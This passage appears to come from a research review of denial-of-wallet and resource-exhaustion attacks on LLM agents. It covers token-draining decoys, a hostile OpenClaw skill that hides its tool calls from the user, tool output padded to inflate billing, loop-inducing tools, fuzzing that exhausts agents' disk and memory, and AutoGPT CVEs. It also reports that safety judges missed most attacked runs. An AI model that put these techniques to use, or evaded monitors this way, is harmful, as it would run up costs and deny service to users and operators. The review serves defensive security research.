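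Zhou and colleagues also prompted the model to check whether its own behaviour was suspicious and to stop if so. Two models trained to judge safety, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, read the complete record of each run, including every tool call. All three methods flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs, although they often flagged runs with an OverThink decoy. Kumar and colleagues had found Llama Guard useless against OverThink. The results may differ because Zhou's team put the decoy in the user's request and let the judge read the entire run.

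Safety judges often miss the attack because they learn to recognise requests for weapons, abuse and the like, and a list of numbers contains nothing of the kind. According to Zhou and colleagues, the self-check fails because the model treats the long sequences as a required part of using the tool, and so does not flag them as anomalous. None of these detectors compared a run's consumption with what the same tool normally uses. A currency conversion that takes 60,000 output tokens would stand out in that comparison, and the paper's conclusion recommends defences of this kind. The researchers also tested fixed caps on tokens and tool calls. The caps limited the loss, but the attack usually still worked within them.

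### The same scheme in a deployed agent

The agent in the simulator can use only one tool for each task. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moved the scheme to OpenClaw, where an agent also has a shell, a file system and web search. The attacker publishes a skill on ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills, and a user can install it with one command. The skill's instructions describe the staged procedure as a check that the data provider requires. A script that comes with the skill takes the place of the hostile server. It examines each sequence, requests the next stage or a retry, and releases the correct result at the end.

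Dong, Lu and colleagues tested three levels. The lowest asks for a sequence of 50 numbers in each of two stages, the middle one for 1,000 in each of three, and the highest for 2,000 in each of five. They ran repeated trials in fresh sessions on three commercial models and report the median. The figures below come from the study's later revision, which uses prices from July 2026. A preliminary version from March 2026 gave different figures. The results below are ranges over the three levels, except for the cost, which is for the highest level only.

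| Model | Input tokens, ordinary | Input tokens, attacked | Factor for input | Output tokens, attacked | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.30× to 16.40× | 567 to 1,273 | $0.019 to $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.74× to 2.87× | 2,139 to 3,667 | $0.008 to $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.79× to 5.12× | 1,943 to 5,333 | $0.187 to $1.011 |

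Eight of the nine combinations returned the expected result. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the highest level, where the conversation outgrew the context window, OpenClaw compacted it, and the agent used $1.01 worth of tokens without delivering the requested result. This counts as a failure for the attacker because it gives the user a reason to investigate, but it is also the worst outcome in the study for the owner, who got the highest bill and no answer. The token count is rough because Dong, Lu and colleagues had to combine the size of the full context window with the tokens used after compaction.

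### Why the factor shrinks and input takes over

The required sequence counts upwards, so an agent with a shell can generate it with a very short script. Gemini began by writing out parts of the sequence and then switched to a script, while DeepSeek used one almost from the start. Gemini's entire output at the highest level was 1,273 tokens, whereas writing out five sequences of 2,000 numbers would take well over 10,000. In the simulator, where the model had to write every number itself, average output was never below 57,000 tokens.

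Scripting also explains why DeepSeek's consumption was nearly the same at all three levels, because a program can handle 2,000 numbers as easily as 50. The number of stages also rose from two to five, which should have added model calls. But in one recorded run at the longest sequence length, DeepSeek made only two extra calls to the skill's script, so its program may have gone through several stages at a time.

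Dong, Lu and colleagues tried to make scripting harder with a variant that changes one value in the sequence at every stage, so that a saved sequence no longer passes. DeepSeek read the new value from each reply and updated its program. In one run, DeepSeek used 3.14 times the tokens of an ordinary run. The variant increased input more than the plain version did in the runs they recorded, but they do not claim that it would defeat a capable agent.

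After scripting, the remaining cost comes from the extra turns themselves. An OpenClaw agent starts every model call with a long prompt that contains the system instructions, the owner's workspace files, the definitions of all tools and the instructions of every enabled skill. P is therefore large in the formula for total input, so even a turn that adds a few lines to the history is expensive. In one Gemini run at the highest level, the attack added nine model calls. The costs that Dong, Lu and colleagues give for Gemini match prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, input makes up about 96% of the 28.6 cents.

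The same long prompt also makes the factor smaller. An ordinary OpenClaw request already consumes 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, so even the extra 100,000 tokens for DeepSeek less than triple the total. The prompt's length does not fully explain the gap between the two studies, because one counts output tokens and the other mainly input tokens. For output alone, the factor was 2.1 to 15.6 in OpenClaw and 65.5 to 658 in the simulator, and most of that difference comes from scripting.

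The gap between the simulator and the deployed agent is much narrower in dollars. At $10 per million output tokens, each attacked run in the simulator would cost between 57 and 90 cents, excluding input. At the highest level in OpenClaw, the attack added 27 cents to a Gemini request and 82 cents to a Claude request, but at most two cents to a request on the cheaper DeepSeek. The simulator poorly predicted how a deployed agent would respond and greatly exaggerated the factor of increase, but the loss it implied was roughly right for an expensive model.

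Dong, Lu and colleagues describe their test as using real billing, but they calculated the dollar figures from token counts at full list prices and call them upper bounds. Most of the input was cached text, which the provider had already processed. At the highest level, 198,223 of Gemini's 218,697 input tokens were cached. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, the attacked request costs about 6 cents instead of 29, and the ordinary request about 0.6 cents instead of 1.9. Caching would then reduce the loss considerably, but the attack would still multiply the cost by about 11, compared with 14.8 at full list prices.

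Dong, Lu and colleagues point out that their baseline represents a normal request to the agent, so their ratios compare the attack with typical use and do not measure how much the skill adds to the same task. The paper also compares one Gemini run at the highest level with a matched ordinary run. The factor there was 8.89, just over half of the 16.40 in the main results. This is a single run, but it suggests that the factor depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

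They also did not let scheduled jobs trigger the skill, to limit costs. If the agent used the skill at each of OpenClaw's 48 default daily check-ins, and every request cost as much as Gemini's at the highest level, the daily cost at list prices would be $13.73 instead of $0.93.

### What the user sees

A user who looks only at the answer will miss the attack, because the answer is correct. But OpenClaw can display each tool call with its arguments in a chat window, so the user may see repeated requests for the same odd procedure. In the terminal interface, the agent can replace these details with short progress messages, and the hostile skill instructs it to do so. A scheduled run may show nothing while it happens, but its activity still appears in the logs and the provider's usage records, which the owner may not read.

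Dong, Lu and colleagues score this as 1/(1 + E), or zero if the answer is wrong. E is the sum of the proportional increases in model calls, calls to the skill's script, retries and waiting time, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 for how visible it is in a given interface. With every weight set to 1, a Gemini run with nine extra model calls and 56 extra seconds scored 0.081, and a DeepSeek run with six extra model calls and 24 extra seconds scored 0.181. Token use rose by a factor of 8.89 in the Gemini run and 3.14 in the DeepSeek run, so in these two cases the attack that increased token use more was easier to notice.

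The score is calculated from recorded activity using weights the researchers chose, and they did not test whether people notice anything. An extra 56 seconds could alarm someone waiting for a headline but go unnoticed in a job that normally takes ten minutes. The distinction between interfaces is still useful because it shows how little the simulator's test of stealth covered. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the answer was correct and whether a detector raised an alarm, but a person watching the tool calls has more information than that.

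### Loops among many tools, and rewritten requests

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, greatly increased token use without an automated search. They wrote 14 simple tools whose replies direct the agent to call another tool, go back to an earlier stage or call the same tool again. One group leads the agent through analysis, validation, refinement and verification, then returns it to the beginning. The researchers added these tools to the 44 ordinary ones of Qwen-Code, a coding agent, and gave it seven programming problems that every model had solved without the added tools. With MiniMax-M2 as the model, the average number of input and output tokens per problem rose 142-fold, from 45,900 to 6.5 million. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it rose only 5.5-fold. With GLM-4.6 it rose 101-fold, to 33.8 million, but about half of that model's total came from a single problem that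 took 123 million tokens. Several of the longest runs exhausted their budget and produced no program, so the attack did not reliably leave the agent able to complete its task.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. In a simpler agent with 100 ordinary tools, accuracy on a set of hard science questions stayed close to normal while consumption rose between 2.5- and 10.8-fold. On short programming exercises, three models fell below 10% accuracy. Lee and colleagues also tried NoWait, which shortens reasoning by blocking words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Consumption still rose up to 15-fold, because NoWait shortens each completion but the loops add more completions. The test conditions favoured the attacker. Hostile tools made up 14 of the 58 in Qwen-Code, more than most owners would install by accident, and the host allowed 1,000 turns per session.

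An attacker can also add calls without controlling any tool. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) reword the request so that it keeps its meaning but leads the agent through more steps. One language model rewrites sample requests, a second criticises the results, and a third distils the successful ones into general strategies for new requests. The researchers derived eight strategies from only 17 samples, and tested six models on 13 sets of questions. With a limit of 15 tool calls per task, the average increase ranged from 1.0 calls for GPT-4.1-nano to 3.3 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. Accuracy hardly changed. For GPT-4o-mini in OctoTools, the study's main agent framework, it fell from 52.86% to 51.23%. One to three extra calls add little compared with the thousands of tokens that a hostile tool can extract, and their effect depends on the tool, since a web search or a second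 model uses far more resources than a line of arithmetic. The attacker must also send the request or be able to alter it on the way.

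## Tool output that is billed again at every later step

When an OpenClaw agent used a hostile skill, most of the cost came from input that the host resent at each turn. *Persistent Billable State*, by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, studies an attack that exploits this repetition. The attacker controls only the output of one remote tool, which they either operate or have broken into. The agent's owner has already connected the tool, and the agent calls it during ordinary work. The attacker has no passwords, no access to the owner's files or network, and no control over the model or the provider.

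### How a search result becomes a recurring charge

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find a report on a data breach from the first quarter of 2026. The agent calls a document search and requests page 1. The hostile service returns 200 partial matches with padding text and points to page 2. The host adds this reply to the history and includes it in the next model call. The model still hasn't found the report, so it requests page 2. This request looks normal because legitimate search services also split their results into pages.

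Suppose each page of search results holds 1,000 tokens and the agent reads ten pages before it gives up. The host resends the earlier pages at each step, so the owner pays for 55,000 tokens of search results, although the ten pages contain only 10,000. The owner would pay for 10,000 tokens if the host kept only the newest page, or 12,250 if it replaced each older page with a 50-token note.

The service supplies the text, but the charge repeats because the host keeps that text in later inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the host should decide separately whether a tool may run and whether its output may stay in later inputs. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers, but earlier tool results can still count as input on later calls. A July 2026 revision of MCP made each request to a tool server independent of the others, but the host still assembles the conversation.

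### Three ways to raise the bill

A hostile result can enlarge the input, make the model write more, or prolong the run. The paper tests six variants of the attack, which it sorts by the method they mainly use:

| Variant | Mainly increases | Behaviour during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Input | Returns padded results of about the same size each time |
| Polymorphic | Input | Varies the form and length of the padding |
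| Stealth | Input | Starts with small results and enlarges them later |
| Adaptive | Input | Adjusts the size according to whether the agent keeps calling |
| Weaponized output | Output | Leads the model to write long analyses or summaries |
| Cross-tool | Number of turns | Sends the agent from one tool to another |

The categories overlap because every variant also gives the agent a plausible reason to take another step. Without that, padding would cost little, since the run could end at the next call. Long output is also expensive in itself. At the prices the paper uses for Mistral Small 4, an output token costs four times as much as a new input token and forty times as much as a cached input token.

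### What the attacks cost

The main experiment consists of 243 runs, some under attack and some ordinary, on six model families. Each run started with a new conversation and lasted about six turns on average. The paper's main measure is the total input of a run divided by the input of its first call. The highest value was 14,293, in a direct attack on Mistral-Large.

The cost figures come from a slightly larger set of 256 runs, of which only 78 used a model with a listed price above zero. Among those 78, the 69 attacked runs had a median cost of about $0.72, roughly 50 times the $0.014 median of the nine ordinary runs. Of the attacked runs, 51 cost more than $0.10, the spending limit in the middle setting of the paper's four proposed host-side limits. The most expensive attacked run cost $3.40, and no ordinary run cost more than $0.025.

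Direct attacks cost the most on average, at $1.43, followed by polymorphic attacks at $1.18. Stealth attacks averaged $0.53 and adaptive attacks $0.34. Cross-tool attacks averaged $0.48 and weaponized output $0.29, but each of these two averages covers only three runs.

These amounts are probably too high for a service with good caching, because Zhang and colleagues charged every input token at the full rate. In a separate test of 40 runs, caching cut the cost by 50.2% on Mistral but by only 0.9% on Groq, a company that runs open models for customers. Longer legitimate work can also cost more than the $0.025 maximum for ordinary runs. Elsewhere in the paper, 24 legitimate multi-step jobs on Mistral Small 4 averaged $0.113, even with the cache discount, when the host increased their budgets as they progressed. A run that costs more than $0.10 is therefore not necessarily under attack.

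GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, so they are also a weak guide to agents in late 2026. The experiments can't show whether a newer model would notice a pointless search sooner, or pursue it for longer because its makers trained it to persist with long tasks.

### How much of the ratio comes from a tiny first call

Each run in the main experiment began with a trigger of 2 to 10 tokens. A small first call makes the ratio very large, even if the run itself hardly changes. The 20-call run used earlier to explain the cost formula, with 1,000 tokens in each tool result, shows the effect:

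| Input of the first call | Total input over 20 calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 230,000 | 115 |
| 100 tokens | 192,000 | 1,920 |
| 10 tokens | 190,200 | 19,020 |

The run in the last row uses the fewest tokens and has the highest ratio. None of the three runs involves an attacker, so an ordinary agent could exceed the paper's highest ratio by starting from ten tokens.

The first calls in the experiment were larger than their triggers because the measure counts everything the host puts into the input. The costs and ratios in the 40-run caching test imply first calls of very roughly 130 to 240 tokens. If the record run, which used a different model, started at that size, its total input was about 2 to 3.5 million tokens, a very large amount for one task. With a first call of 2,000 tokens, the same tool results would have produced a ratio of roughly 900 to 1,700. By this estimate,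 the small first call inflates the record ratio about tenfold.

Ordinary runs in the same experiment provide a better baseline. Their ratios were already high:

| Model family | Median ratio, ordinary | Median ratio, attacked (lowest to highest variant) | Attacked divided by ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 440 to 5,778 | 12 to 162 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2 | 107 to 331 | 3 to 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 1 to 119 | less than 1 to 3 |
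| Mistral-Large | 23.7 | 269 to 5,561 | 11 to 235 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55.1 | 1,426 to 3,847 | 26 to 70 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.0 | 485 to 1,011 | 485 to 1,011 |

The table covers the four variants that increase input, because the other two did not run on every family. Qwen's last figure is high because its ordinary runs ended after a single call. In the other five families, the attack multiplied consumption by a factor ranging from less than 1 to 235, depending on the model and variant.

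Agents use far more tokens on realistic tasks, even without an attack. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured whole runs on tasks such as airline bookings and telephone support. An ordinary task took an average of 179,400 tokens with Qwen3.8-Flash and 139,300 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Multiplying these figures by 14,293 would give about 2.6 billion and 2 billion tokens. The paper also tests the same kind of attack by inserting 128 kibibytes of text into a tool result, or about 33,000 tokens at four characters per token. If ten later calls included this text, it would add about 330,000 tokens and roughly triple the cost of the task before any cache discount. That is a large number of extra tokens, though the factor is far smaller than 14,293.

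### Keeping, dropping or compressing the history

To find out how much of the cost comes from keeping old results, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks under three policies for the host's history. The host kept every earlier result in full, replaced each one with a marker of its source, or compressed them into a short summary. A fixed program extracted the facts for the summary without calling another model. The agent started each task afresh under each policy, so it could act differently when information was missing.

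The experiment used 12 tasks, each with two kinds of tool result. In the first kind, every new result repeated all the facts found so far and added some meaningless data, so the agent could safely lose the older results. In the second kind, each result contained one record that the agent would need later. Testing three policies on two providers, Groq and Mistral, took 144 runs, and one run failed before its full cost was known.

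With results of the first kind, keeping the full history on Mistral cost 35.9% more than dropping it and 30.0% more than compressing it. On Groq, it cost 22.3% and 21.2% more, respectively. Keeping the history cost more in 47 of 48 comparisons. In the exception, the agent wrote so much more after losing its history that the extra output cost more than the saved input. The median difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per run.

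When results were dropped, the agent succeeded on each provider in only 2 of the 12 tasks that needed them. With results compressed into summaries, it succeeded in 10 of 12 on Mistral and 11 of 12 on Groq, about as many as with the full history. An agent can therefore continue its work without the padding, at least when a program can separate the facts in a result from the padding. That is presumably easier for a list of records than for a web page or an error log.

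### Why keeping the history adds only 21% to 36%

The paper's two headline results measure different things. The ratio of 14,293 compares a whole run with its own first call, so it includes every extra turn and every new result. The history experiment compares two whole runs of the same task, one in which the host keeps old results and one in which it drops them. In both runs, the model reads each new result once and the owner pays for it, so the difference between them comes only from rereading old results.

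Those repeats matter little in a short run, but the comparison changes sharply as the run gets longer. The table uses the formula's usual values, a first call of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens each. The last column assumes that cached input costs a tenth of the full rate. The table leaves out the model's own output and the markers that replace dropped results.

| Model calls | Input, all results kept | Input, only the newest kept | Ratio of tokens | Ratio of cost with caching |
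|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 230,000 | 59,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | 299,000 | 17 | 5.0 |

In the history experiment, keeping everything raised input by 38% on Groq and 46% on Mistral, close to the first row. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) makes a similar calculation, comparing full history with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens per call when each turn adds 500. Full history costs about 6 times as much at 100 turns and 13 times as much at 200, but by the same arithmetic the limit saves nothing before about turn 16. The increase of 21% to 36% therefore reflects short tasks, and a hostile tool could make retention more expensive if it could prolong the run.

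Routinely deleting old tool output is a poor default for hosts because it can raise costs. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted parts of the history in 9,400 runs of two coding agents, with no attacker involved. When they waited two turns before deleting, the number of tasks solved fell significantly in only 5 of 42 tests. But once they accounted for caching, deletion didn't lower the cost in any of the 42 tests and raised it significantly in 26.

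Deleting old tool output raised costs in two ways. First, changing an old turn loses the cache discount on everything after it. Second, agents fetched deleted material again. When all tool output older than two turns was deleted, an agent called Trae reread material 4.6 times as often, its median run grew by 73%, and its estimated cost rose by 67%. The other agent's runs grew by 19%. Its cost would have fallen by 29% if every input token had the same price, but with caching it rose by 20%.

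These findings are compatible with the savings that Zhang and colleagues measured. In their cost comparison, later results repeated every useful fact, so dropping an older result gave the agent no reason to fetch it again. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted real source code and test results that the agent sometimes still needed. With an unfamiliar tool, a host cannot determine in advance whether the agent will need a result again, and deleting one it does need adds turns.

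### Why the longest runs cost the most

The owner pays for the history again at every turn, so an attacker has a reason to prolong the run even if each tool result has to be smaller. On Llama 3.3, all nine direct attacks ended within two turns, with an average ratio of 22.6. The adaptive variant averaged 117 and the stealth variant 386. But on GPT-4o and Mistral-Large, direct attacks produced much higher ratios than either the adaptive or the stealth variant, so which variant is most expensive depends on how the model responds.

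Across 24 combinations of model family and variant, the ratio correlated with the average number of turns (0.79) and the number of tool calls (0.81). Zhang and colleagues also compared ratios in 44 attacked runs, counting only the first two, three or four turns. The more affected families had ratios about four times as high as the less affected ones over the complete runs, but only 1.5 times as high over the shortened runs. Most of the gap between families therefore arose in later turns, when some models continued their runs and others ended them.

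The factors of 100 or more in the main experiment disappeared in a further test where the attack could not add turns. Every run, attacked or ordinary, had four turns and four tool calls and completed its task. The direct attack cost 25% more than an ordinary run on Groq and 31% more on Mistral, and the adaptive variant cost 19% and 24% more. The stealth variant cost 12% less on Groq and the same on Mistral, presumably because its results had little time to grow in four turns.

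Longer runs also cost more when there is no attacker. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) estimated the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs, taking caching into account. The number of turns alone accounted for 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of tool results accounted for 4%. The longest tenth of runs had a median of 168 turns, compared with 36 for the shortest tenth, and their median cost was seven times as high, even though their tool results were smaller.

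Part of this link is true by definition, as Kumar and Pandey acknowledge, because the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its turns. The growth rate is more informative. Runs with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much, well below the fourfold increase that the squared term alone would give. Caching explains much of the difference, since about 98.6% of input came from the cache, and the smaller results in longer runs explain some of the rest. Large results could still be harmful despite the 4% figure, because a typical tool result in these runs had between 118 and 286 tokens, and a hostile tool can return many times that.

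Adding turns can greatly increase token use even when the history barely grows. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes using extra turns against automated scammers, by giving their agents harmless tasks that never reach a satisfactory end. In one version, three agents with incompatible standards try to agree, and each round receives only the latest objection from the previous one. Over 50 rounds, this version used 568 times as many tokens as a baseline without the task. A single agent that kept adding its earlier answers and criticisms to the input reached 2,487 times the baseline.

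Factors of this kind depend on how long the experimenter lets the run continue. *CARI* (2026) reports a 2,004-fold increase over complete ordinary runs, which avoids the problem of using a tiny first call as the baseline. However, the attack requested 100 attempts, and the host had no limit on steps. The paper attributes the size of the increase to the number of attempts.

Without such a limit, the length of an attacked run is hard to predict. In 11 polymorphic attacks on Llama 3.3, at least half the runs ended after a single model call and cost the owner nothing extra. One of the others continued until its total input was 2,436 times the input to its first call.

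## Flaws in agent software that let a request exhaust the machine

The computer an agent runs on has a fixed amount of disk space, memory and processor time. A request that fills the disk or the memory can stop the agent for everyone who uses it, even if it adds little to the token bill.

*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents an automated testing tool called AgentDoS. In tests of 20 popular open-source agents, AgentDoS found 36 flaws that let a request exhaust the machine, spread across 16 of the agents. The attacker in the study is anyone who can type requests into the agent's web page, with no access to the server and no control over the model or the tools.

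### Acquiring, using and releasing a resource

A program acquires a resource, uses it and should then release it. To summarise an online report, for example, an agent creates a file, saves the report in it, reads the text and deletes the file. Before saving the report, it should check that the report is not too large and the disk has room for it. Luo and colleagues trace the flaws to software that doesn't check sizes, or that releases resources late or not at all.

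The attacker's method depends on when the agent releases the resource. If the agent frees its memory after each request, a single request has to use up all the memory. If it keeps data until the chat session ends, the attacker can add a little with each message. One agent stored every database result in a chat record that it cleared only at the end of the session. By default, it sent none of this record to the model, so the record could keep growing without the conversation reaching the context window limit.

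If the agent never releases the resource, the attacker can also spread the attack over many sessions. One agent that downloads papers for literature reviews allowed about ten requests per session and 30 seconds per download. Luo and colleagues estimate that about 300 megabytes could be downloaded in that time. The agent never deleted the files, and anyone could start a new session. At that rate, downloads run one after another would fill a 10-gigabyte disk in about 17 minutes, with 34 downloads over four sessions, and a one-terabyte disk in about 28 hours.

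Developers have a reason to keep so much, because an agent decides for itself which earlier results to use and they can't easily predict which files it will need again. In the five best-known agents, tools that download files accounted for 38% of the places in the code that stored data permanently. The other 62% served the developers, for instance by logging each run. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32425* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the agent platform AutoGPT set no size limit on its container logs before version 0.6.32, so heavy use could exhaust the server's disk.

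### Reaching the flaw with a sentence

Fuzzing tests a program by sending it many varied inputs and watching for failures. Directed grey-box fuzzing uses partial information about what happens inside the program to steer those inputs towards suspect lines of code. Traditional fuzzers often vary an input by flipping single bits, which rarely turns one meaningful request into another, so AgentDoS uses a language model to write the requests instead.

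It first analyses the agent's code without running it. It marks the lines that add to a growing list, fetch or parse a web page, or write to a file, and works out when the agent releases the data. It then discards lines that a user cannot influence or that already have a size check. This left 2,025 suspect lines across the 20 agents.

For each one, the language model receives the chain of functions that leads to the line and the agent's own instructions about its tools. If the line belongs to a download tool, the model writes a request for a download. AgentDoS sends the request, records which code runs and how much memory or disk space it takes, and calculates a score. With the weights used in the experiments, the score is:

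S = ½(1/x + L) + ½R − N

Here x is the distance in the program between the code that ran and the suspect line, and L is a language model's rating of the wording, up to 15 points. R is the percentage of the machine's memory or disk space that the request used. N is the number of times AgentDoS has already selected the request for improvement, and including it stops AgentDoS from working on the same request indefinitely.

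As long as a request misses the suspect line, the distance term 1/x is at most 1, so the rating of the wording affects the score far more than the distance does. Once the request reaches the line, the resource-use term R can outweigh the other terms. On a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory, using an extra 80 megabytes adds one point, which offsets the penalty for one earlier selection.

The language model then rewrites the request with the highest score. If the request triggered the wrong tool, the model changes the wording to suit the right one. If the request reached the suspect line, the model tries to make the request use more resources, sometimes by adding links to test files that are very large or deeply nested. AgentDoS sends all the requests in one session if the agent keeps data until the session ends, and otherwise starts a new session for each request.

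### Thirty-six flaws and one baseline

Luo and colleagues gave each agent the smallest machine its developers recommended, or 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk if they recommended nothing. AgentDoS reported a flaw when the agent stopped responding while running the suspect line. The researchers reviewed all 36 reports and confirmed them. The tests show that requests can stop these agents on small machines, but exhausting larger machines would take more time or larger files.

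| When the agent releases the resource | Suspect lines | Memory flaws | Disk flaws | Flaws per 100 suspect lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the request | 1,566 | 11 | 6 | 1.1 |
| At the end of the session | 286 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Never | 173 | 0 | 14 | 8.1 |

Lines of code that never release their data were about seven times as likely to contain a confirmed flaw as lines that release it after the request. All 14 of these flaws affect the disk. These agents are written in Python, which automatically frees memory when nothing in the program refers to it, but a file stays on the disk until someone deletes it.

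The paper also reports that AgentDoS found 36 of the 38 known flaws (94.7%). The share of all flaws it finds is probably much lower, because the two missed flaws came from a random sample of 103 suspect lines that AgentDoS had not flagged. If the other unflagged lines contain flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 39 and found only about half. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the 20 agents probably contain more than 38 flaws of this type.

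Luo and colleagues compared AgentDoS only with AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that also writes requests in plain language but looks for user input that reaches a dangerous function, such as one that runs commands. Given the same suspect lines of code and the same test for failure, AgentFuzz found 3 of the 38 flaws, all 3 of which AgentDoS had also found. It missed 30 because it did not try to increase consumption after reaching the line, and 5 because it started a new session for every request. AgentFuzz's developers had not designed it to increase consumption, so the comparison mainly shows that a tool has to try to do so to find these flaws.

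A version of AgentDoS that never rewrote its requests still found 16 of the flaws. In those cases, the language model's first request, based on the code and the agent's instructions, was enough to stop the agent. The full search took about six hours and $44 worth of tokens per agent, which an attacker could easily afford.

### A missing check in AutoGPT

AutoGPT lets users build agents from blocks that each do one job. *CVE-2025-32422 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in how two of these blocks work together. One goes through a list and passes each item to the other, which downloads it.

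The download block limits the time for each file, but nothing limited the number of items in the list or the total disk space they could use. At 100 megabytes per file, the size in the record's example, every download could finish within its time limit, and a hundred would fill a 10-gigabyte disk. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10, with a high effect on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity.

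According to NVD's *CVE-2025-32436 Detail* (2026), an AutoGPT block that adds sound to videos kept its temporary files until all the other blocks had finished. A loop within the run could therefore fill the disk before AutoGPT deleted anything.

Luo and colleagues report that AutoGPT now limits downloads to 100 megabytes each and 1 gigabyte per run, and deletes each run's files when it ends. The per-run limit matters most because it stops an eleventh 100-megabyte file, which the per-download limit alone would allow. Ten simultaneous runs could still use 10 gigabytes unless AutoGPT also limits the number of simultaneous runs or their combined disk use.

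The researchers reported all 36 flaws to the developers. By publication, 15 had CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued software flaws. Seven of these were in AutoGPT, five in AgentScope and three in SuperAGI. The paper hides some digits of the CVE numbers, but six public records for AutoGPT, including the two above, match the rest. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50693 · Significant Gravitas · Autogpt* (2026) and OffSeq's *CVE-2025-32437* describe screenshots and videos that pile up on the disk. OSV's *CVE-2025-32423* (2026) concerns a block that extracts text, and NVD's *CVE-2025-32393 Detail* describes a news-feed reader that did not limit the time or memory used to parse a feed.

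AutoGPT version 0.6.32 fixed two of the six flaws, and version 0.6.63 fixed the other four. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-32422 (GCVE-0-2025-32422)* (2026), the download flaw's CVE number was reserved on 8 April 2025 and published on 18 June 2026, more than 14 months later.

### Processor time, connections and child processes

AgentDoS tests only memory and disk, but a separate AutoGPT flaw affected the processor. Tenable's *CVE-2026-33235* describes an AutoGPT block that fills in text templates and evaluates the expressions they contain. A sandbox kept these expressions away from protected parts of the program but did not limit how long they could run. One long-running expression could hang the server for all the customers who shared it. AutoGPT fixed the flaw in version 0.6.52.

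There is less evidence about network connections and child processes, which are programs that an agent starts. A machine can handle only a limited number of each at once, so an agent that keeps opening connections or starting programs without ending them can fail in the same way. AgentDoS examines network requests, but only because their replies take up memory. In a small example involving child processes, an agent tested by Shapira and colleagues left two background scripts running without a stopping condition.

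### Loops that only the model can end

An agent can also keep a machine busy by repeating its work. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which an agent can keep repeating actions that cost money or enlarge its stored data, with no effective limit on the repetition. A simple version looks like this:

```
history = the user's request
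repeat:
    reply = call the model with history
    if reply has no tool call: stop
    result = run the tool
    add reply and result to history
```

The loop ends only when the model replies without a tool call, as in Codex. The model may call a tool in every reply if a search keeps returning nothing useful or a hostile page keeps prompting it to search again. Limiting the loop to 20 repetitions would end it whatever the model writes.

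Hou and colleagues found a loop in Bisheng, an open-source agent platform. It calls the model again whenever the last reply requested a tool, and adds each web search to the history. Bisheng is one of the four agents in which AgentDoS found no flaws. AgentDoS missed this loop because it looks for exhausted memory or disk space, and the loop mainly uses model calls.

A loop that adds to the history with every call often ends by itself when the history no longer fits in the context window. If the first input is 2,000 tokens, each result adds 1,000 tokens and the window holds 131,072, this happens after about 130 calls. By then, the run has used 8.6 million input tokens, which cost about $11 at $1.25 per million.

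A loop with a constant input does not gradually fill the context window, so it can continue for as long as the program runs. LiteRAG, a project in the study, asks the model for a plan and tries again whenever it cannot read the reply or rejects the plan. If such a loop sent 2,000 tokens every ten seconds, it would use 17 million tokens a day, costing about $22. Only 19 of the 68 failures that Hou and colleagues confirmed involve a growing history or other growing data, so the context window probably would not stop most of them.

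### How the scan works and how often it errs

Hou and colleagues search for these loops with IAL-Scan, a program that analyses code without running it. It supports eight frameworks, or software libraries for building agents. IAL-Scan translates each framework's terms into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits, then uses this description to build a graph of how execution can move between actions. The graph includes moves that the framework makes automatically, such as calling a tool the developer registered in a different file.

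IAL-Scan then looks for paths that lead back to their starting point and include a resource-intensive action or growing data. For each path, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner loop, for example, does not stop an outer loop that keeps restarting it. Finally, a language model removes candidates that appear harmless, but it cannot add new ones.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects with 33.4 million lines of code. It found 340 candidates, and its language model kept 74. Two researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six reports, about 8%, were false alarms. In each, the loop was real but had a limit that IAL-Scan did not recognise, such as a framework default.

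| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations among several agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Other agents or evaluators that restart the work | 5 |

The number of missed failures is much less certain. The researchers found seven by checking locations that only a coding agent or another language model had reported, but they did this only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had at least one candidate. Nearly 6,300 projects were left unchecked. The language model's choices also varied across three runs on the same 340 candidates. It kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, and the main result comes from the best run.

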